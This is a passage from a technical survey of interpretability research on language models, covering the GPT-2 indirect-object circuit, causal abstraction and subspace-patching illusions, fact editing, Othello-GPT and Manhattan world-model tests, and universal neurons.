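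When the team replaced the numbers together, the effect was 112.3, but the effects of replacing them one at a time added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons reinforce each other. Part of the gap may come from measuring effects as changes in a ratio, because such changes multiply. If 100 numbers each raised the ratio by 4%, their separate effects would add up to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50.

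The team tested attention heads on longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If the sentence continues with "was caring", "she" is the nurse, which fits the stereotype. If it continues with "was screaming", "she" is the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and copied only the heads' attention weights from the pronoun to earlier words. Ten of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads were enough to match the effect of all 144. The other heads may still matter, because many of them have the opposite effect and partly cancel out. Of the three most influential heads, one attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical profession, one to the words after it, and one to the other profession.

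The logarithm of the total effect correlated at 0.35 to 0.45 with people's ratings of how strongly each profession is associated with a gender, so GPT-2's associations partly follow human ones. To test the singular "they", the team replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The effects were much smaller and spread evenly over the layers. The team concluded that the models had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. But "they" can also refer to several people, and the test could not separate the two uses.

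### How GPT-2 finds the indirect object

The most detailed account of a behaviour in GPT-2 concerns how it completes texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher score than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 cases. The scores differed by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

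A simple algorithm solves the task. It lists the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out something close to this. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the final scores, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each stage they used path patching, which replaces a head's activation with its activation on a sentence with three unrelated names, but lets the change directly affect only a chosen later part of the model.

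The heads fall into seven classes:

| Class | Where the heads act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" from the word before |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Attend to "went", find the trace of "John" there and record its position too |
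| S-inhibition heads | "to" | Attend to the second "John" and pass the information on, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise the score of that name |
| Negative name movers | "to" | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | "to" | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads, named for the subject (John), could steer attention away from John by passing on either the name itself or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two with altered sentences and found that both matter, but position matters more. They then patched the duplicate-token and induction heads. Activations from sentences with a different position lowered the score difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Activations from sentences with a different name in the same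 position had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore mostly supply position information, roughly "avoid the second name", rather than the name "John".

People have the notions "repeated name" and "second position", but they wouldn't use either one here. A reader understands that John is giving the drink away, so somebody else must be receiving it. In the templates, the giver is always the repeated name, so ordinary test sentences can't distinguish "giver" from "repeated name". Wang and colleagues separated the two by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after John and Mary are introduced and before John gives the drink away. Both names now occur twice, and a person would still answer "Mary". GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of such cases, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. When the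 extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 uses repetition as a proxy for "giver", and that the two match only in familiar sentences. The model still preferred the right name about three quarters of the time, so something else must also help it tell the names apart. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens in the sentences that repeat "Mary", where the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary".

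### How much the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. They did the same to heads inside the circuit at positions where those heads play no part, which left only 1.1% of all head-position combinations intact. The score difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's performance. They call this property faithfulness.

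A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. A smaller version, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model, while the larger circuit came within only 0.46. The heads missing from the smaller version still matter. When the team removed all the name movers from GPT-2, the score difference dropped by only 5%, because the backups took over. Testing the name movers only by removing them would therefore have suggested that they hardly contribute.

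Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. Let *F* be the average score difference, *M* the model, *C* the circuit and *K* any set of heads in the circuit. If the circuit is complete, then

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small for every *K*. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for sets that made it large, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The smaller circuit did about equally badly in this search, so on the hardest test the extra heads brought no clear gain.

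The 87% is also a comparison of averages. If the full model had a score difference of 3.5 on each of two sentences, a circuit with differences of 7 and 0 would count as perfectly faithful, because those also average 3.5. The circuit includes only attention heads. The blocks of neurons were left in place, and the model can't do the task without any of the blocks after the first layer.

GPT-2's success rate depends on the test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for GPT-2 Small, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found. They checked only whether the right name was more probable than the other name, and its probability averaged 49%. A stricter test, requiring the right name to be more probable than every other word, could explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues' circuit explains why GPT-2 gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", which is only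 part of why it writes "Mary".

### Matching an algorithm to a network

An attention head's output contains many numbers, so finding the heads that transmit a position doesn't isolate the position itself. Causal abstraction addresses this by pairing the variables of a human-readable algorithm with components of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the usual test, which has four steps:

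1. Write down an algorithm with at least one intermediate variable. For IOI, the variable can be whether the giver is the first or the second name.
2. Choose a component of the network to represent that variable.
3. Copy the component's value from one text into a run on another, and work out what the algorithm would answer after the same swap.
4. Count how often the network gives that answer. The resulting percentage is the interchange intervention accuracy.

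In one test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The giver is the second name, so the algorithm outputs "Juana". Copying the value "first" from another text, where the giver is the first name, should change the algorithm's output to "Kristi" without changing the sentence. If copying the component's activation from that text also changes the network's output to "Kristi", the component behaves like the algorithm's variable in this case.

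The component is usually a direction or a subspace. If *h* is the activation in the mango run, *h*′ the one from the other text and **v** a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

*h* + (**v**·*h*′ − **v**·*h*)**v**

which changes the position along **v** and nothing at right angles to it. Distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, finds **v** by training. It adjusts the direction until patches along it produce the answers that the algorithm predicts.

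Makelov and colleagues used this method on GPT-2 Small to look for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name. They patched at the last word of the text, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where the signal should be passing through the residual stream. They also searched the block of neurons in layer 8, to which Wang and colleagues had assigned no significant role. The table gives the share of the score difference between the two names that each patch removed. At 100% the names score equally, and above that the wrong name usually scores higher.

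| What the patch replaced | Score difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Gradient direction in the stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| All neurons in the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |

The gradient direction is the direction in which a small change to the stream most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Makelov and colleagues computed it from those attention scores and did not train it to change the answer. It works almost as well as replacing the whole stream, which is some of the best evidence that a single direction in GPT-2 can represent a variable people would recognise. But the figures measure only the intended change, not side effects.

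### The subspace illusion

The last two rows of the table seem inconsistent. Replacing every neuron in the block slightly helped GPT-2 give the right answer, but replacing one direction within the same block removed nearly half of the score difference. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and argue that the patch works by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

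They illustrate it with a tiny network that copies its input, *x*, to its output. Unit 1 equals *x* but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is always 0, but the network would multiply any other value by 2 and add it to the output. A third unit carries *x* to the output and does all the real work. Here is what happens when an experimenter patches a run on 1 with activations from a run on 5:

| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
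|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Patching the sum of units 1 and 2 changes their values along the diagonal direction between them. The sum must become 5, as in the other run, while the difference stays at 1, so the units take the values 3 and 2. Unit 2 is then active for the first time and adds 4 to the output. The patch combines unit 1's information about the input with unit 2's influence on the output, though neither unit has both in normal operation. Judged only by the output, this direction looks as good as unit 3.

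GPT-2 has many dimensions available for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, a block's 3,072 neurons add to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues split the direction they had trained in the block into a part inside this disconnected space and a part outside it. Patching along the disconnected part necessarily had no effect. Patching along the connected part removed 13.5% of the score difference, compared with 46.7% for the full direction. After a similar split of the direction trained in the residual stream, patching along the connected part still removed 127.5% of the score difference, which was most of the full direction's effect. The team therefore accepts the direction in the stream as a genuine representation of position and rejects the one in the block.

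### The reply to the illusion argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test would also classify unit 3 as an illusion, although Makelov and colleagues consider it the genuine one. Unit 3 is the direction (0, 0, 1), which splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part is disconnected because its effects on the output cancel: 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. In their calculation, patching with only the connected part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so four fifths of the effect disappears.

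That calculation leaves the connected part shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the loss in this network, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss even larger. The direction becomes (0, 0.89, 0.45), the patched units become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Unit 3 then passes the test, but so does the illusory direction, because the network has a single output and therefore only one connected direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and unit 3 keeps 20%. Neither version of the test picks out the honest unit, so the objection holds for the small network, though not quite for the stated reason. In GPT-2, where the connected space has up to 768 dimensions, the test did separate the two trained directions.

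The reply also argues more generally that real activations cover only a small region of the available space. Nothing prevents the direction in which they vary from extending partly into the disconnected space, so even a faithful representation will usually have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge something similar in their example, where rotating the axes of the three units can put the illusory direction in the place of the faithful one. The labels therefore depend on the choice of axes, as they did for size and colour. They answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of one block with the stream that bypasses it, which are physically separate parts of the design.

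Wu and colleagues also doubt that the search in the block found anything. The direction it returned switched the answer in 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time by their count, and they report accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the other measure, arguing that several parts of a circuit often contribute to the same signal, so a part that reliably removes half of the score difference matters even if it can't switch the answer alone. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the conference version of the original paper.

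### When a part has more effect than the whole

The same oddity appears in the residual stream, where patching the trained direction removed 140.7% of the score difference and patching the whole stream removed only 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction.

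In the small network, the rule holds exactly. Patching the sum of units 1 and 2 raises the output by 4. Patching their difference gives the units values of 3 and −2, which lowers the output by 4. Patching both units changes the output by 0, the total of these two effects. A training method that rewards larger effects will select the sum and leave out the difference, whose effect normally cancels the sum's.

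Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on language models. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, patching a trained direction in the last activation before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire text did. Across fourteen models, directions trained to match the effect of replacing the text, rather than exceed it, came close to that effect. At some places inside the networks, the usual training also found directions with clear effects even though copying the whole activation there had none.

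This supports Makelov and colleagues' view of what matters when locating a concept. Copying the whole block transfers everything that GPT-2 computed there, and it didn't move the answer towards the wrong name. A strong effect from one direction in that block is therefore poor evidence that GPT-2 normally sends the position through that direction. In the residual stream, there is better evidence for the gradient direction than for the trained one, because the gradient direction wasn't selected for its effect on the answer, and its effect stays below that of the whole stream.

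### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks only for straight directions and flat subspaces. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a concept could lie along a spiral or another curved shape. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the alignment, the map between activations and variables, may be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm that solves the task then fits any network that solves it, provided that:

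- the possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has activations that would produce each possible answer;
- the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

This is because, if no information has been lost, an unlimited map can recover the exact text from an activation, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The fit would then be perfect even if the network itself never computed that variable.

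The experiments came close to this extreme. Sutter and colleagues tried to fit the IOI algorithm to Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, using a reversible neural network as the map. This map fit every model with random weights almost perfectly, although none of those models can do the task. It also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which had failed to learn the task. In the largest model, the straight-line method reached high accuracy only as the model learned to solve IOI during training.

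A flexible map can thus supply an algorithm that the network lacks, much as a flexible probe can memorise random labels. Sutter and colleagues found a sign of memorisation here too, as accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. But in a small network that judges whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their map was too small to fit it.

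Requiring a simple map avoids the problem, but the test then assumes that GPT-2 stores concepts linearly. If GPT-2 stored a concept along a curve, a search for straight directions could miss it, but a search that allowed any curve might also find the concept in a random network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. Testing on new names and on random networks, and comparing simple maps with complex ones, reduces the risk of crediting the network with something the map computed. Searches for straight directions need these checks too, because the directions were sometimes more accurate than the model itself.

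### Locating and editing facts

If patching shows where a model stores something, it should also show where to change it. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL with causal tracing. They disturbed the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored activations from an undisturbed run one place at a time. The places where this recovered the answer pointed to blocks of neurons in the middle layers. Their editing method, ROME, rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix in such a block.

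*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, tested whether locating a fact by tracing helps with editing it. It found that one can change a fact by editing weights in layers other than those where tracing locates it. The tracing results did not indicate which layer would be best to edit when replacing one fact with another. The team also tried other kinds of edits, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In one of these variants, the tracing results were related to how well the edits worked, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better.

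Makelov and colleagues explain how an edit can succeed in a layer that never held the fact. ROME adds a rank-one term to a weight matrix *W*, which adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by the activation's component along one direction. Patching a block's activation along **v** changes the block's output by a multiple of *W***v**. A rank-one edit to *W* can produce the same change whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up, without altering the activation. Every successful patch along one direction therefore has an approximately equivalent edit, even if the patch works through a pathway the model normally leaves unused.

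Makelov and colleagues also cite studies in which editing one fact in a model often failed to change others that follow from it. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also expect to find it in Italy. An edit that changes only the model's answer about the city gives it a new completion for one sentence, but not the connected beliefs that a person would have.

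## Tests in which the underlying structure is known

No one knows which variables GPT-2 should compute when it processes text about the Eiffel Tower. If a probe for a concept fails, the model may lack the concept, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels. Board games, street maps and simulated planets avoid this problem because the experimenter can work out the correct state for every input. The experimenter can then tell when a method or a model is wrong. For example, SAEs missed features that Korznikov and colleagues had planted. Knowing the correct state also makes it easy to apply Harding's requirement that a representation be capable of error.

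### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, starting with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player has to know the colour of discs all over the board to know which moves are legal, and a disc's colour can change many times.

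Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model only on lists of Othello moves. The model has 8 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5, or that there is a board. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

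The copy trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

The team then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. In the model trained on random games, linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% for a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong about only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% on random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

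To test whether the model uses this representation, the researchers adjusted the activations at the latest move, in five successive layers, until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they compared these with the model's eight most probable moves and counted every wrong or missing one. Over 1,000 cases, adjusting the activations reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could never arise in legal play, so memorized games could hardly supply the correct moves, but the average still fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

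### "Mine" and "theirs"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model and changed only the labels, from black and white to "mine" (discs belonging to the player whose turn it is) and "theirs" (the opponent's discs). A linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for the best linear probe with the old labels.

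The two sets of labels are related like this:

| Player to move | Disc | Black? |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Yes |
| Black | Theirs | No |
| White | Mine | No |
| White | Theirs | Yes |

A disc is black when exactly one of the statements "White is to move" and "the disc is mine" is true. As with the tree that is present when exactly one of two units is on, a linear probe can't decode this pattern, so only the nonlinear probes worked. The linear probes were right 75% of the time, close to the score of a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest. On average, about 53% of squares are empty, so such a probe would be right about 76% of the time.

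The model's concept was separable, but it differed from the one the researchers first tried. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of projecting our preconceptions onto a model. They add that "mine" is sensible in hindsight, since the rules treat both players alike. Any human player has this concept too, so the failure of the linear probes was little evidence about whether the model's concepts were human-like. A researcher who tested only for black and white could have concluded that the model had no simple representation of the board.

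The new directions also made interventions simpler. Adding one vector per layer changed the owner of a disc with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 for no intervention, and a similar change erased a disc with an average of 0.02. These figures are also a partial check for side effects, because legal moves depend on many squares and an intervention that disturbed other squares would usually have produced wrong moves. Few of the interventions on GPT-2 had such a check.

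The result doesn't depend on the details of the original model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes reach 99.5% accuracy with the same labels and succeed even on a one-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, on Othello and used an unsupervised method to match their features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

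### One board or many rules

From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the legal moves appeared in an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the complete board. The order should be the reverse if the model first worked out the board and then used it to find the moves. They suggest that the model has several ways to find a legal move, and that late in the game simple clues are enough, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs. The model still uses the board at that stage, because changing its internal board after move 30 altered the predicted moves almost as reliably as it did earlier in the game.

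The model seems to work out the board from many local rules, whereas a person would learn one rule for all squares and directions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of these local rules, which a 2024 analysis found in the model. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This is often right, because the new disc may have captured the row. But suppose Black plays A4 when B4 is already black and C4 is white. Nothing in that row changes colour, and the rule gives the wrong owner for C4 unless other rules outweigh it.

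The patchwork of local rules counts against a human-like procedure more than against a human-like concept. It may also be partly due to the design of transformers. Othello-GPT represents all 64 squares in the same stream, so a neuron that checks row 4 can't be reused for row 5, and even a network that had learned the capture rule perfectly would need separate copies of it. The analysis couldn't exclude a single compact algorithm working alongside the local rules. In any case, the rules together produce a clean direction for the owner of each square, which an experimenter can change without disturbing the rest of the board.

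### A map of Manhattan

A program can make almost perfect predictions with a poor model of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

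They therefore test longer continuations. In their main experiment, models learned to predict taxi routes in Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The models had the architecture of GPT-2, in sizes that match GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL. Two measures compare a model with the map:

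- Compression tests pairs of routes that have led to the same intersection and have the same destination. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction tests pairs of routes that have led to different situations. The model should allow the continuations that are possible in one but not in the other.

| Routes used for training | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
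|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes in varying traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on both measures. The current location was easy to decode even from models that failed the tests, so this is another case in which information is available but the models do not use it consistently.

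However, a model can get a low score from very few errors. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the model, and the pair failed if any turn had a probability above 1% after one route and below 1% after the other. If each continuation has 50 turns, that makes 1,500 comparisons, so a model with random mismatches on only one turn in 2,000 would score about 0.47. Distinction has a different weakness. A driver who knew the map perfectly but always took the shortest route would give most legal turns a very low probability, and so would appear not to know them.

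The researchers used 6,400 generated routes to reconstruct the map that each model seemed to follow, adding a false street only when a route required one. The maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The models' mistakes therefore didn't look like random errors by a system with the right map.

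Detours exposed the same problem. The model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its journeys legally. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the model ranked lowest, the completion rate fell to 66%, and at a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The model trained on random walks still completed 51% of its journeys when the chance was 75%.

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello when they tested the two models that Li's team had trained. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction, but the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. Yet a nonlinear probe could identify the state of about 90% of squares in the championship model. With a 10% chance of a random detour at each move, the championship model completed only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the other model. It had trained on far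 fewer games, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount.

The team also gave large language models of the time puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further statements were possible. Its compression score was 0.21.

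### Planets without gravity

A model may contain the right variables and still not rely on them when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by fine-tuning a trained model on many small sets of examples. In every set, the correct answer depends only on the state of the world. A model that relies on that state should give the same answer for two inputs that share it, and usually different answers for inputs that don't.

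They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass, with no role for distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to the correct law.

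That comparison isn't quite fair. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the orbits contain very little information about *m*₁, while the comparison model received *m*₁ directly. This may account for part of the failure. Predicting an orbit also doesn't require the concept of force, since Kepler described the orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on why the model missed Newton's law, argues that inductive biases guide what transformers learn about the world. Vafa and colleagues also cite a study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity. Both points are consistent with Locatello's theorem that separating concepts depends on assumptions beyond the data.

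The results for Othello are more surprising, given how clearly the board can be decoded. Vafa and colleagues randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each board position and trained models on a few examples. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer starting from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game gave no advantage.

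Their explanation is that the models tend to group boards by their legal moves. When they trained a model further to output the board itself, it often got some discs wrong, but its wrong board allowed the same moves as the right one. Two boards with the same legal moves call for the same prediction of the next move, so training on that prediction does less to make the model distinguish them. A whole board is also a very specific state, and giving boards random labels doesn't test whether a model would reuse information about who owns a particular square. The finding limits what can be concluded about how a model uses its board representation in new tasks, but it doesn't invalidate the results of interventions on single squares.

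### The same picture from two networks

Kumar and colleagues compare two tiny networks, each of which draws a single picture, and the two pictures are practically identical. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. A researcher can also display each neuron's activations across the pixels as a picture, and so see everything the network computes.

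One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose the most interesting, and received a new generation made by randomly changing the networks behind them. The networks started small and could gain neurons and connections. The team took the networks that produced a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rearranged each network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes, then gave a copy random weights and trained it by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the trained copy's skull looked the same as the original.

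The two networks differ greatly in their internal patterns. The evolved skull network computes only 24 distinct patterns. Left-right symmetry appears in its early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained copy has many more patterns, often with fine ripples that don't resemble a skull, and left-right symmetry appears only in its output.

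The team also varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved networks, changing one weight opened the skull's mouth, changing another made it wink, and changing a third swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained copies, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that ordinary training also produces such representations in large models.

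They looked for a tidy organisation in the trained copy along directions instead of single neurons. Principal components didn't reveal one, and moving the weights in random directions still damaged the trained picture more than the evolved one. Networks with a more standard kind of neuron gave similar results. But the comparison covers three pictures judged by eye, with no score for how fractured a network is.

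The evolved networks also had a large advantage, because people chose among pictures made by random changes to the weights, so networks whose changes made sense to people were more likely to survive. The trained copy saw one fixed picture, which contained no evidence that a mouth can open while the eyes stay the same. The evolutionary method itself doesn't seem to explain the difference, because earlier experiments used it to reproduce chosen Picbreeder images and got networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues think the lack of a fixed goal may matter more. They leave open whether training one network on many skulls would lead it to represent symmetry.

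Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave a total of 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Such failures would follow if a model had separate procedures for what people treat as one operation, but the image failure could also result from a poor representation of apes' hands. Kumar and colleagues also cite better evidence from studies of models' internals, which found that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb, each valid for a limited range of numbers. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) develops the hypothesis in theory, describing networks that produce the same outputs on ordinary inputs but respond differently to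 interventions.

### From toy worlds to natural data

Probes of GPT-2 can't be expected to match the accuracy of the Othello probes. Every Othello game follows the same rules and each sequence of moves leads to one definite board, while the web pages GPT-2 learned from may be ambiguous, mistaken or about nothing in particular. The warning about labels still applies. If a linear probe fails to find a concept in GPT-2, a closely related concept may still have a simple direction, but there are no known rules that would help researchers guess which concept it is.

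What the training data contains probably matters for GPT-2 too. Models of both Manhattan and Othello were more coherent after training on random sequences than on sequences that people or route planners had produced for a purpose. GPT-2's training text resembles the championship Othello games, since people rarely write down every combination of circumstances that could occur. A GAN's training data has a similar gap when every conference room in the photographs has chairs. Wang and colleagues' extra sentence about Mary's good day, which made GPT-2 err far more often, is somewhat like a detour in the Manhattan tests.

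The skull result applies less directly to image generators because a GAN trains on thousands of faces in which mouths open and hair changes independently, variation that a single skull image lacks. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that GANs have surprisingly interpretable directions, but point out that the experiments that found them change inputs or activations, whereas their own change weights. The difference matters because a tidy component can come from untidy weights. In Othello-GPT, a patchwork of rules produces one usable direction for each square, and the channels that control hair or a smile in StyleGAN2 could have equally untidy origins.

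## Whether separately trained networks learn the same concepts

The two skull networks that Kumar and colleagues compared produce the same image with very different internals. If this were typical, we could learn little about trees from a tree unit in one GAN, because the next training run might produce a GAN without one. But if networks with different random seeds, designs or training data repeatedly learn the same component, it is unlikely to be an accident of training. It probably reflects something in the data, or in the world the data came from, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

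Agreement between networks wouldn't show that a component is human-like. Two networks could both learn "tree or hedge", especially if they trained on the same photographs. They could also agree on ordinary cases and differ on odd ones, as the commenter predicted for tree units and plastic Christmas trees. Suppose a unit is on for 100 pictures of real trees in a collection of 10,000, and its counterpart in another network is on for the same 100 and for the collection's 5 pictures of plastic trees. The units' correlation is 0.98, although they disagree about every plastic tree.

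### Neurons shared by copies of GPT-2

In *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues used five copies each of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random seeds. They chose the same design and the same data to give universality its best chance. The comparison had four steps:

1. Run 100 million tokens of text through the five copies and record every neuron's activations.
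2. For each neuron in one copy, find the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, and average the four correlations.
3. Do the same with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer of the other copies.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. A neuron counts as universal if the difference is above 0.5.

The mixtures contain the same information as the original neurons, but spread over different axes. If a neuron matched the mixtures as well as it matched the original neurons, the match would not be evidence about single neurons.

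In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 Small but 1.3% in Pythia 160M, a model from another family. Pythia 160M has the same number of neurons as GPT-2 Small, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

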